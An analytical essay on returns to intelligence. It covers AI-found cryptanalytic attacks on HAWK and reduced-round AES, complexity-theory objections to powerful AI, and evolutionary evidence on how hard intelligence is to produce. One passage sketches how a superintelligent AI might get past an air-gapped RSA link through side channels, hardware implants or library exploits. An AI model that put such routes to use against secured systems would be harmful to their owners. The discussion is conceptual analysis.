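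In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST for systems that quantum computers could not break. They broke it at full strength with about an hour's computing on a laptop, and longer keys would not have protected it. Their attack used a theorem from 1997, but experts had examined SIKE for years without seeing the connection. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on a specialist website, the weakness lay in extra information that SIKE's users had to exchange, and the general problem behind the scheme may still be hard.

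AES has a much better record. NIST adopted it in 2001, and it has probably received more scrutiny than any other cipher. It scrambles data by repeating a procedure, called a round, ten times for a 128-bit key. Cryptanalysts, who look for attacks on ciphers, measure their progress on versions with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds. The best attack on the full cipher saves only about two bits over trying every key, so it takes about as much work as trying 2^126 keys instead of 2^128.

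| Rounds of AES-128 | Operations in the best attack before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^40 |
| 7 | about 2^99 |
| 10 (full cipher) | about 2^126 |

A laptop can carry out the attack on five rounds in an instant, while the attack on seven is far beyond all the world's computers. In twenty-five years of work, capable people have reduced the full cipher's security by about two bits. That is good evidence of very low returns to human-level intelligence on this one task, though NIST chose AES from 15 candidates because it seemed likely to resist attack.

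### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two main attacks it found with its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The attacks are evidence that AI can find weaknesses that specialists have missed.

HAWK, the target of one attack, is a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists it among the nine schemes left after 18 months of evaluation. A HAWK public key describes a lattice in disguise, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Most of the computation goes into finding shortest steps in a lattice, which takes exponentially longer as the number of dimensions rises. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry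 in the lattice would halve the security level, but nobody knew of such a symmetry until Mythos found one.

Anthropic estimated that attacking HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers offered as a challenge, took 2^64 operations before the discovery and 2^38 after it, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis), counts one run of the computationally heavy step and gives 2^62 and 2^38, a factor of about 17 million. By either estimate, the attack is practical at this size. Straznickas and Weis recovered two secret keys, each within a few hours on a single server.

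The attack is still impractical at the key sizes meant for real use. For HAWK-512, it reduces the dimension of the hardest lattice problem from 452 to 257 and the estimated work from 2^150 to 2^108. For HAWK-1024, the work falls from 2^288 to 2^182. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size restores the lost security. HAWK-1024 is harder to break with the new attack than HAWK-512 was thought to be before it. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, which larger keys would spoil, and Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported the next day that the scheme was out of the competition.

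The return on the idea depends on how we measure it. It cut the work of attacking HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, which is equivalent to making computers 4.4 trillion times faster. A forger still gains nothing, because 2^108 operations are also impossible in practice. But the reduction was decisive for NIST, which has to choose a standard.

The other attack is on AES with seven of its ten rounds. Earlier attacks required guessing nine bytes of the key. Mythos found a way to avoid guessing one of them, which cut the number of guesses by a factor of 256, and then found shortcuts to offset the extra calculation this required. The running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster. But an attacker would have to persuade the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take 1.3 trillion years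 at a trillion messages a second. The attacker could use fewer messages by accepting a longer running time, but then the larger of the two numbers falls only from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of six to seven times.

### What the attacks cost

Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's prices. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours. Its human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several copies of Mythos worked together, and one found a way to use the crucial idea after another had rejected it as infeasible.

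The model ended its first runs on AES by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then sent it a few short messages telling it to stop looking for easy results and not to switch to another cipher. The main idea came three days later, and by the time it was refined, the model had written about a billion tokens (word fragments) in total. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

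Anthropic has a commercial interest in such claims, but anyone can check the HAWK result by running the program and seeing whether it recovers a key. An outside cryptographer confirmed it within hours. The AES result exists only on paper. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thought it was much less interesting than the HAWK result and doubted whether the speed-up would survive if someone worked out every detail. He considered the HAWK attack very meaningful, partly because it used no fundamentally new mathematics and Mythos had instead applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it.

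That assessment suggests that more intelligence would help an attacker more against public-key systems than against ciphers like AES. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy, leaving little structure for an attacker to use. Public-key systems such as RSA and HAWK need a mathematical object that gives the key's owner a shortcut. Only a handful of suitable objects are known, and too few experts have studied them for anyone to be certain that attackers have no shortcut of their own. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) likewise suggested that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it found.

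Hengyi Luo announced another attack on HAWK that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. It uses different mathematics from Mythos's attack and is weaker, leaving a lattice problem in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 instead of 257. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) claims a more drastic attack, in which the computation needed grows only as a power of the key's size. If the claim is right, doubling the key would not rescue HAWK after all, but the method depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers.

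### Ciphers that few people have examined

CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, gives broader evidence than two selected successes. Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, took most of the tasks from schemes submitted to past NIST competitions. A program checks each attack by running it against a fresh secret key. Five leading language models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack. The models may have remembered some of the published attacks, although the researchers often found them using a different approach.

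Another 142 schemes had no known practical attack, and the models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, after only two queries to the system holding the key. Some of the other breaks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification rather than deep flaws in its mathematics.

Many of these schemes had left their competitions early and few people had looked at them since, so the lack of a known break was weak evidence of strength. LEA, a standard cipher for small devices, is a similar case. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^86 operations, and Anthropic reports preliminary results in which Mythos's attack takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken. Returns to intelligence in cryptanalysis therefore look high only where people have done little work.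 Christiano's example of Go is similar, because people had put little work into Go programs before DeepMind took up the game.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size used to protect bank accounts. Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that no practical break existed. Anthropic had discovered a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which surprised an independent researcher who reviewed it. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

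### The complexity argument and Gwern's reply

Some writers extend the argument from hardness to everything an AI might do. The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out their reasoning in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disputes each step. These writers claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces become exponentially harder as they grow, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Those problems would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run, so even AI far beyond human ability would change very little.

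Gwern's most convincing reply is that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which few people need. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It is in theory as hard as anything in NP, yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million places that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, so a delivery company would gain almost nothing from an exact answer.

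The technologist Ramez Naam, one of the writers Gwern answers, cited the difficulty of simulating molecules, including protein folding, as evidence that AI would improve slowly. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can. It didn't have to solve every conceivable case, because proteins in living cells fold quickly and reliably, and their shapes have patterns that a program can learn.

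Gwern also points out that the theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as how fast a computer runs, although these may decide which of two agents wins. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots would not need to solve every problem in NP to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than people. Small advantages also add up. Gwern takes the example of a chess program rated 476 points above the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Under the rating formula, its expected score against him is 94 per cent. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

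Naam also made an argument about cognitive reinvestment, assuming that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is 70 per cent of its own level. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself. Naam's result also depends on starting each design from nothing. If earlier work still counts, moving from level I to I + 1 takes 2I + 1 further units. A machine at level I that does I units of work a year therefore needs just over two years for each step, so intelligence rises steadily, with neither an explosion nor a collapse.

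These replies refute the claim that hardness makes powerful AI impossible or unimportant, but they don't show that returns to intelligence are high. Some of them concern resources rather than intelligence, since anyone with enough money can buy more computers. A problem with good approximate solutions may leave little for a cleverer agent to add, as in the travelling salesman problem, where approximate solutions can come within 0.05 per cent of the best route. Gwern thinks we can learn little from complexity theory about what humans or AIs can do, except that neither is omnipotent.

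### How much of the world resembles a cipher

A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent defended the limits in a discussion of Gwern's essay. He imagined two people who throw away their computers and build devices that run only a text editor and RSA, connected by a wire. He argued that even a superintelligence could not read their messages without breaking RSA or gaining access to one of the devices. Gwern agreed that an AI could not guess an AES key, but suggested that it could send a drone to record the sounds or radio signals the devices give off.

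Intelligence agencies already work this way. Gwern lists US National Security Agency methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, including intercepting computers in the post to add hardware and tapping the private cables between Google's data centres. Attackers can also get in through software. Before its work on ciphers, Anthropic had found that Mythos could exploit programming errors in several major encryption libraries. An attacker needs only the easiest route, so once the cipher is no longer the weakest part of a system, strengthening it further does not make the system safer. The two people with the wire avoid software attacks only by giving up nearly everything else a computer can do.

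Both men are right about different things. The devices show that people can set some problems that a far more intelligent opponent cannot solve, which helps anyone defending against one. They do not show that such an opponent would be weak in general. As lazygraduatestudent himself noted, an AI may never work out perfect play in Go, but it can still beat every human player, because people find the game hard too.

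Ciphers also differ from most tasks because their designers look for structure that an attacker could use and remove it, which nobody has done to diseases or bridges. A codebreaker learns nothing from an almost correct key, although an almost optimal bridge still carries traffic. The codebreaker must also find the one key in use, while an engineer who cannot analyse one design can choose another. People can make other tasks easier by changing the environment, as in Gwern's example of warehouses where they paint lines on the floor so that robots need not navigate as well as a human would.

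Greater intelligence helps almost as little with some other tasks as it does with cryptography. Passwords and access controls are designed to be hard to break, and competition makes share prices hard to predict. Hard problems also arise in nature, and lazygraduatestudent gives the example of predicting chaotic systems. But these are a minority of the things people want to do, so although cryptography shows that returns to intelligence can be close to zero on a particular task, it gives little reason to expect the same of medicine or engineering.

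### Intelligence as a key to be found

The comparison with ciphers is also useful for thinking about how hard intelligence is to obtain. Building an intelligent machine may be like finding a key, where getting 127 of the 128 bits right is worth no more than getting none. Developers would then see no progress until the last step brought complete success, and they could not tell from earlier results how close they were.

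The difficulty of such a search depends on whether partial success is visible. Without that feedback, finding a 40-bit key can take 2^40 attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. If every correct bit produced a visible improvement, a searcher could test the bits one at a time and finish within 40 attempts, much as a lockpicker feels each pin set separately.

Animals at many levels of intelligence clearly make good use of what they have. If intelligence were like a cryptographic key, every brain short of the human one would be useless. Gwern describes a rough progression from ants with about 250,000 neurons, which can do simple planning, to mice with 71 million, which learn tricks and solve mazes, to humans with 86 billion. Neuron counts are a crude measure, and his ranking of behaviour is informal.

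The way developers train AI is even stronger evidence. A training program adjusts billions of numbers in a language model in small steps, each of which slightly reduces its errors in predicting text. This works only because a partly trained model predicts better than a random one. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* describes a 2025 argument that no neural network could learn to break AES by training on encrypted data, because every wrong key is equally useless and small steps get no closer to the right one. Training fails on problems like this, yet it has produced most of the recent gains in AI.

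A single discovery can still be all or nothing. Van Gent and Pulles showed exactly how much a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but their result gave attackers no advantage until Mythos found such a symmetry. If AI needed one more idea of that kind to reach some level of ability, progress towards that level could stall and then jump. The evidence from animals and training does not exclude this, but it does count against the stronger claim that everything before the last idea is worthless.

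Sudden success at a task is also weak evidence that intelligence increased suddenly. Anthropic reports that within a single year, language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. But a new attack requires many correct steps in a row, so small gains in accuracy per step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The number of successful attacks would have stayed close to zero until 2026, even though the models' underlying abilities had been improving for years.

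## How hard intelligence was for natural selection to produce

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human minds from single cells. Many people conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead, should find it easier to produce intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers made a similar argument.

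Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was not very hard for evolution. It is therefore not extremely hard for engineers, who will probably succeed before long. The first claim is certain, but both inferences about difficulty need support, because evolution may have succeeded on Earth through extraordinary luck, and engineers may lack something that evolution had.

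Evolution had an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat them. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10^24. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations a second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations a second. With simpler or more detailed neuron models, Shulman and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16.

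Engineers could skip much of evolution's work. Most natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would cut the computing needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The size of evolution's search therefore does not settle how hard intelligence would be to engineer.

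### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Biologists can calculate how slowly natural selection works. Suppose a mutation has an advantage s, meaning its carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as other animals. Most such mutations disappear, because at first only one animal has the mutation, and it may die young. The chance that such a mutation spreads to the whole population is only about 2s.

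To see why, let p be the chance that the descendants of a single copy survive. They die out, with probability 1 − p, only if every copy in the next generation founds a line that dies out. If the number of copies passed on varies randomly around an average of 1 + s (a Poisson distribution), then

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p),

and for small s the solution is close to p = 2s. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which 2s is divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few animals have most of the young, luck matters more and a useful mutation is more likely to vanish. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked the rule by simulating a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results matched 2s closely for small advantages and fell below it for large ones.

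A mutation that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone in a population of N. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. The ratio starts at about 1 to N and must reach about N to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of N². At a growth rate of s per generation, this takes about ln(N²)/s, or 2 ln(N)/s, generations.

Yudkowsky takes the example of a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so the mutation needs 2 × 13.12/0.03 = 875 generations to spread through the population. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is about 22,000 years, and the mutation has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. Population size makes little difference compared with the size of the advantage. In a 2007 blog post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he gives 768 generations for a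 population of 100,000.

| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations (N = 500,000) | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 219,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 656,000 |

Yudkowsky compares evolution to car makers who need a thousand generations to adopt each 2 per cent improvement to an engine, and who have only a 4 per cent chance of adopting it at all. He concludes that evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years is a smaller advantage than it sounds. The comparison slightly understates evolution's speed, because many independent improvements can spread at once, but each one still spreads very slowly.

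### The hominid timeline

Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it increased. If it had, later gains in the human line should have taken far longer than earlier ones. He says the step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. The oldest known *Australopithecus* fossils are only about 4.2 million years old, which would make the first step about 2.4 million years, still longer than the second.

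This comparison depends on the choice of species, and the first step may have involved a smaller gain than the second. Yudkowsky replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Brain size is the easiest of these to check. Typical figures are about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, 900 for *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for modern humans, who appeared about 300,000 years ago. Brains therefore grew by about 190 cubic centimetres per million years in the first interval and 300 in the second. Proportionally, they grew by about a third per million years in both.

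Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that humans have no close rivals. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up. For example, if full grammar had been far harder to evolve than a simple language of single words, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve the simple language while our ancestors were evolving grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has poison good enough to take over from the rest.

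This argument is weaker than the one from timing. It assumes that chimpanzees would have gained from a simple language as much as our ancestors did, but they may have had less use for one. Humans may also have eliminated their closest competitors. Neanderthals lived until about 40,000 years ago, and scientists still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction.

Yudkowsky's best argument concerns mutations that depend on one another. If mutation B is useful only to animals that already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common. If C needs both, selection cannot favour it until B is common too. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread fully. If each must finish spreading before the next can start, there was time for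 at most about 270 in a row, or about 90 with a 1 per cent advantage. The next mutation can start somewhat earlier than this assumes, but it also has to arise and survive its first generations, when it could be lost by chance.

Evolution therefore had no time to build a complicated new organ of thought in the human line. This fits the anatomy, since human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Whatever made humans so much more capable, it needed few successive changes in design. (Some of the difference also comes from culture rather than better brains.)

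### Did selection on brains intensify?

The fossil intervals measure time, but how hard intelligence was for evolution to produce depends on how much selection took place in that time. Yudkowsky himself thinks it extremely plausible that selection on brains became much more intense in our ancestors, because the more they did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having good ones. A scorpion's survival may depend more on its armour.

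This could reverse the conclusion. Suppose selection on brains was ten times as intense after *Homo erectus* as before. If one unit of effort is a million years of selection at the earlier intensity, the first 450 cubic centimetres would have taken 2.4 units and the next 450 would have taken 15. Difficulty would have risen about sixfold even though the fossils showed steady progress.

Yudkowsky replies that selection cannot have been making up for ever smaller improvements. If the advantage of a typical mutation had fallen from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, each would have had a tenth of the chance of spreading and taken ten times as long to spread, so evolution would have slowed drastically. He therefore thinks that if selection was heavy, the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees is huge and each further improvement was still worth having.

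The reply has two weaknesses. The formulas set a minimum for the advantage in offspring, but even a tiny difference in ability can bring many more children if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. Yudkowsky accepts that this preference would inflate the value of intelligence in a way that would not carry over to an AI working on a scientific problem. The formulas also describe a single new mutation, whereas traits such as brain size depend on thousands of genetic variants already present in the population. Selection can enlarge the average brain by making many of those variants slightly more common, even if each has only a tiny effect.

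Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, and elephant brains are about three times as large. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky acknowledges that inferring better thinking from larger skulls takes many steps. The record is therefore compatible with difficulty that rose moderately between apes and humans, but it rules out a rise so steep that natural selection, however concentrated, would have stalled within six million years.

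### Why success on Earth may mislead

All of this evidence comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where intelligence arises on most planets that have life with one where it arises on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, if the universe is large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where intelligence evolved have observers.

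Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story about a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are in those rooms if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of them makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel,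 so heads and tails are equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence was easy to evolve, because 10^1000 times as many planets would then contain people like us. This support could outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, which makes the assumption hard to trust. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives some chance to an infinite number of people like themselves should become certain of it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can learn nothing about how hard intelligence was to evolve from the fact that we evolved. We have to rely on details that observers would not be guaranteed to see, such as when each evolutionary step occurred and what evolved in other animals.

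### Hard steps and lockpickers

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is very rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it is much longer, and that on most planets the star dies before intelligence evolves.

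Carter explained this by supposing that our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps, transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each is longer than the time available. His original candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ, so life on a planet that stays habitable twice as long is four times as likely to complete two of them.

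In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) worked out what the survivors of such a process would see. He imagined a lockpicker with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the times from shortest to longest might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but we can't tell which of the other three belongs to the lock that takes 100 hours on average.

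Yudkowsky gives a simpler version with two locks. Lock A is equally likely to open at any moment in 200 hours, and lock B at any moment in 20. Suppose someone opened them one after the other in two hours. Before they started, the chance that A would take between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B between 0.4 and 0.5 was (0.1/200) × (0.1/20). Swapping the two times gives the same product. Lock A's greater difficulty makes success rarer, but in the attempts that succeed, A is no more likely than B to have taken longer.

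The same reasoning applies to any number of hard steps. Among the successes, n hard steps fall at random within the available time and divide it into n + 1 gaps, counting the time left over at the end. The gaps are equally long on average, however hard each step was, though they can vary widely in any one history.

Earth is 4.6 billion years old, and recent estimates suggest that the warming Sun or a lack of carbon dioxide will kill most life in roughly another billion years. Having one billion years left out of 5.6 billion suggests between four and five hard steps. Watson (2008) gave a best guess of about four. Carter had assumed in 1983 that life would last as long as the Sun, but he raised his estimate of the number of hard steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

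The evidence allows a fairly wide range for the number of hard steps. If there were seven, the chance of finishing them all with at least a fifth of the time remaining would be 0.8^7, or 21 per cent. If there were a hundred, it would be about two in ten billion, so the model rules out the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck at every stage of building a brain.

It also limits how lucky the evolution of humans from apes could have been. Suppose there were five hard steps, and that the last could begin only once apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees existed. That last step then took six million years, while the average gap between steps is nearly a billion. If the four earlier steps were scattered at random over 4.6 billion years, the chance of such a short final gap is about 0.5 per cent. This is why Yudkowsky considers the time from *Australopithecus* to humans too short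 for a hard step. He allows 50 million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans. The chance of a final gap that short is about 4 per cent, so a hard step there is unlikely but possible.

Timing alone cannot, however, rule out one lucky change in the last six million years if other animals could have had it much earlier. The wait for that change would have begun when the previous hard step ended, perhaps 600 million years ago, and that gap is not suspiciously short. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step occurred after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

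### The case against hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps at all. It considers the five most popular candidates from earlier proposals: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years around that average. If the steps fell at random, the typical variation would be nearly as large as the average gap. The hard-steps model therefore doesn't particularly predict such regular spacing, although its supporters have treated the spacing as evidence for it.

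The main reason for calling these events improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues describe other explanations for why an event might appear unique. The first lineage to emerge may have prevented later ones by occupying the available habitat, as the first living cells may have done. The event may also have happened more than once, with the other lineages dying out without trace. Algae and plants descend from cells that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost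 certainly not have recognised them as a separate case.

Mills and colleagues explain the long delay before humans evolved by changes in the environment. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of Earth's history and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Carter rejected the idea that evolution usually works quickly because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it for so long, but a lack of oxygen would have done so.

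They do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Their account also does not explain why large animals lived in breathable air for 400 million years before one of them built a civilisation. Astronomers may eventually test it, since oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if the early steps were easy. The choice between the two explanations matters less to engineers than it seems to, because most of the delay came before animals existed, from problems of chemistry and cell biology that nobody has to solve again to build a computer.

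### Clever crows and octopuses

Animals outside the human line give more direct evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, however unlikely that was, but they need not find that crows did. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets like ours and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first.

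Intelligence has evolved separately several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains for their size, good memories and some ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to catch insects, and a captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

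These cases are good evidence that going from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use does not require extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and those cells may have been very unlikely to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many groups of animals but rely on some of the same ancient proteins and genes.

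It is also unclear whether evolution could have built human-level intelligence from the brain of an octopus or a crow. Shulman lists this final stage as a possible hard step in a set of slides. The absence of another surviving species at our level is only weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach it may usually prevent others from following, by taking over their habitat or driving them to extinction. Mills and colleagues note that tool use, problem-solving and the ability to follow another animal's gaze all occur in other species, so humans seem to differ from them in degree. Together with the timing, this makes a hard step between crow-level intelligence and ours possible but not very likely.

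### From evolution to engineering

Intelligence might be hard for engineers to produce even if it was fairly easy for evolution. Yudkowsky argues, however, that every stage should be easier for engineers, because they can reach designs that natural selection cannot. He gives the example of freely rotating wheels, which are very efficient. One exists inside ATP synthase, the molecule that produces most of a cell's fuel. But evolution has produced such wheels only a handful of times, and never as an animal's limb, because every intermediate form would have to be useful to the animal that had it. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it directly.

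Yudkowsky writes that a problem natural selection solved after 10^100 tries cannot be very hard in an absolute sense, because natural selection is so stupid. This argument is convincing where evolution progressed through many small improvements, but less so where it needed luck. For example, 10^100 random guesses would also be enough to find a 332-bit encryption key, which no engineer could find by being clever. If some step in evolution resembled guessing a key, evolution's success on Earth would not show that the problem was easy.

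However, engineers do not have to repeat such a step if they can copy the result. Yudkowsky points out that if every attempt to build a mouse-like mind failed, researchers could study actual mice. He says that if AI development ran into a hidden hard step, many different systems would improve quickly and then all get stuck at about the same point, somewhere below the general intelligence of a mouse. Because evolution from mice to humans probably involved no hard step, a system that got past that point might improve rapidly.

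A further objection is that difficulty may rise at a different rate for engineers than it did for evolution. Engineers could find every stage easier than evolution did and still find the later stages much harder than the earlier ones. Suppose they take 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus*. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get that far and less than two million more to reach modern humans. At the same ratio, the engineers would be nearly finished, but they might need another 90 years.

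Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but says it would astonish him. He argues that humans and chimpanzees share almost all of their brain structure, so anyone who could build the brain of *Homo erectus* would already have done nearly all the work of building a human one. He adds that nobody has evidence for such a mismatch, which makes a theory that needs one less likely.

His reply works best if engineers build something like an animal brain. He concedes that an AI might match *Homo erectus* on many tasks by entirely different methods, as chess programs match people, and that these might not extend to the rest of what humans do. Language models have in fact learned to write essays and computer programs without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee, and their developers trained them on human writing, which natural selection never had. The time evolution took between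 one species and the next is therefore a poor guide to how long each stage of AI development will last.

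## Why evolution has not made brains larger

Evolution's timing is a poor guide to AI development, but some sceptics think the point at which human brains stopped growing is evidence that machines will meet diminishing returns soon after they pass the human level. They argue that humans depend on thinking more than any other animal does, so natural selection would have made them more intelligent if that had brought them more surviving children. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago and have not grown since, so the sceptics conclude that people must be near the point where extra intelligence stops helping.

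### The Algernon argument

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gave an early version of this argument as a warning about attempts to make people cleverer: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse called Algernon and then a man brilliant, but both soon decline.

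Gwern developed the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010), where he used it to explain why most supplements sold as brain boosters disappoint. If slightly more of some chemical made people much more intelligent without any drawback, a mutation that raised its level would probably have appeared long ago and spread to everyone. A pill that works should therefore have a small effect or a hidden drawback, unless something prevented evolution from making the same change.

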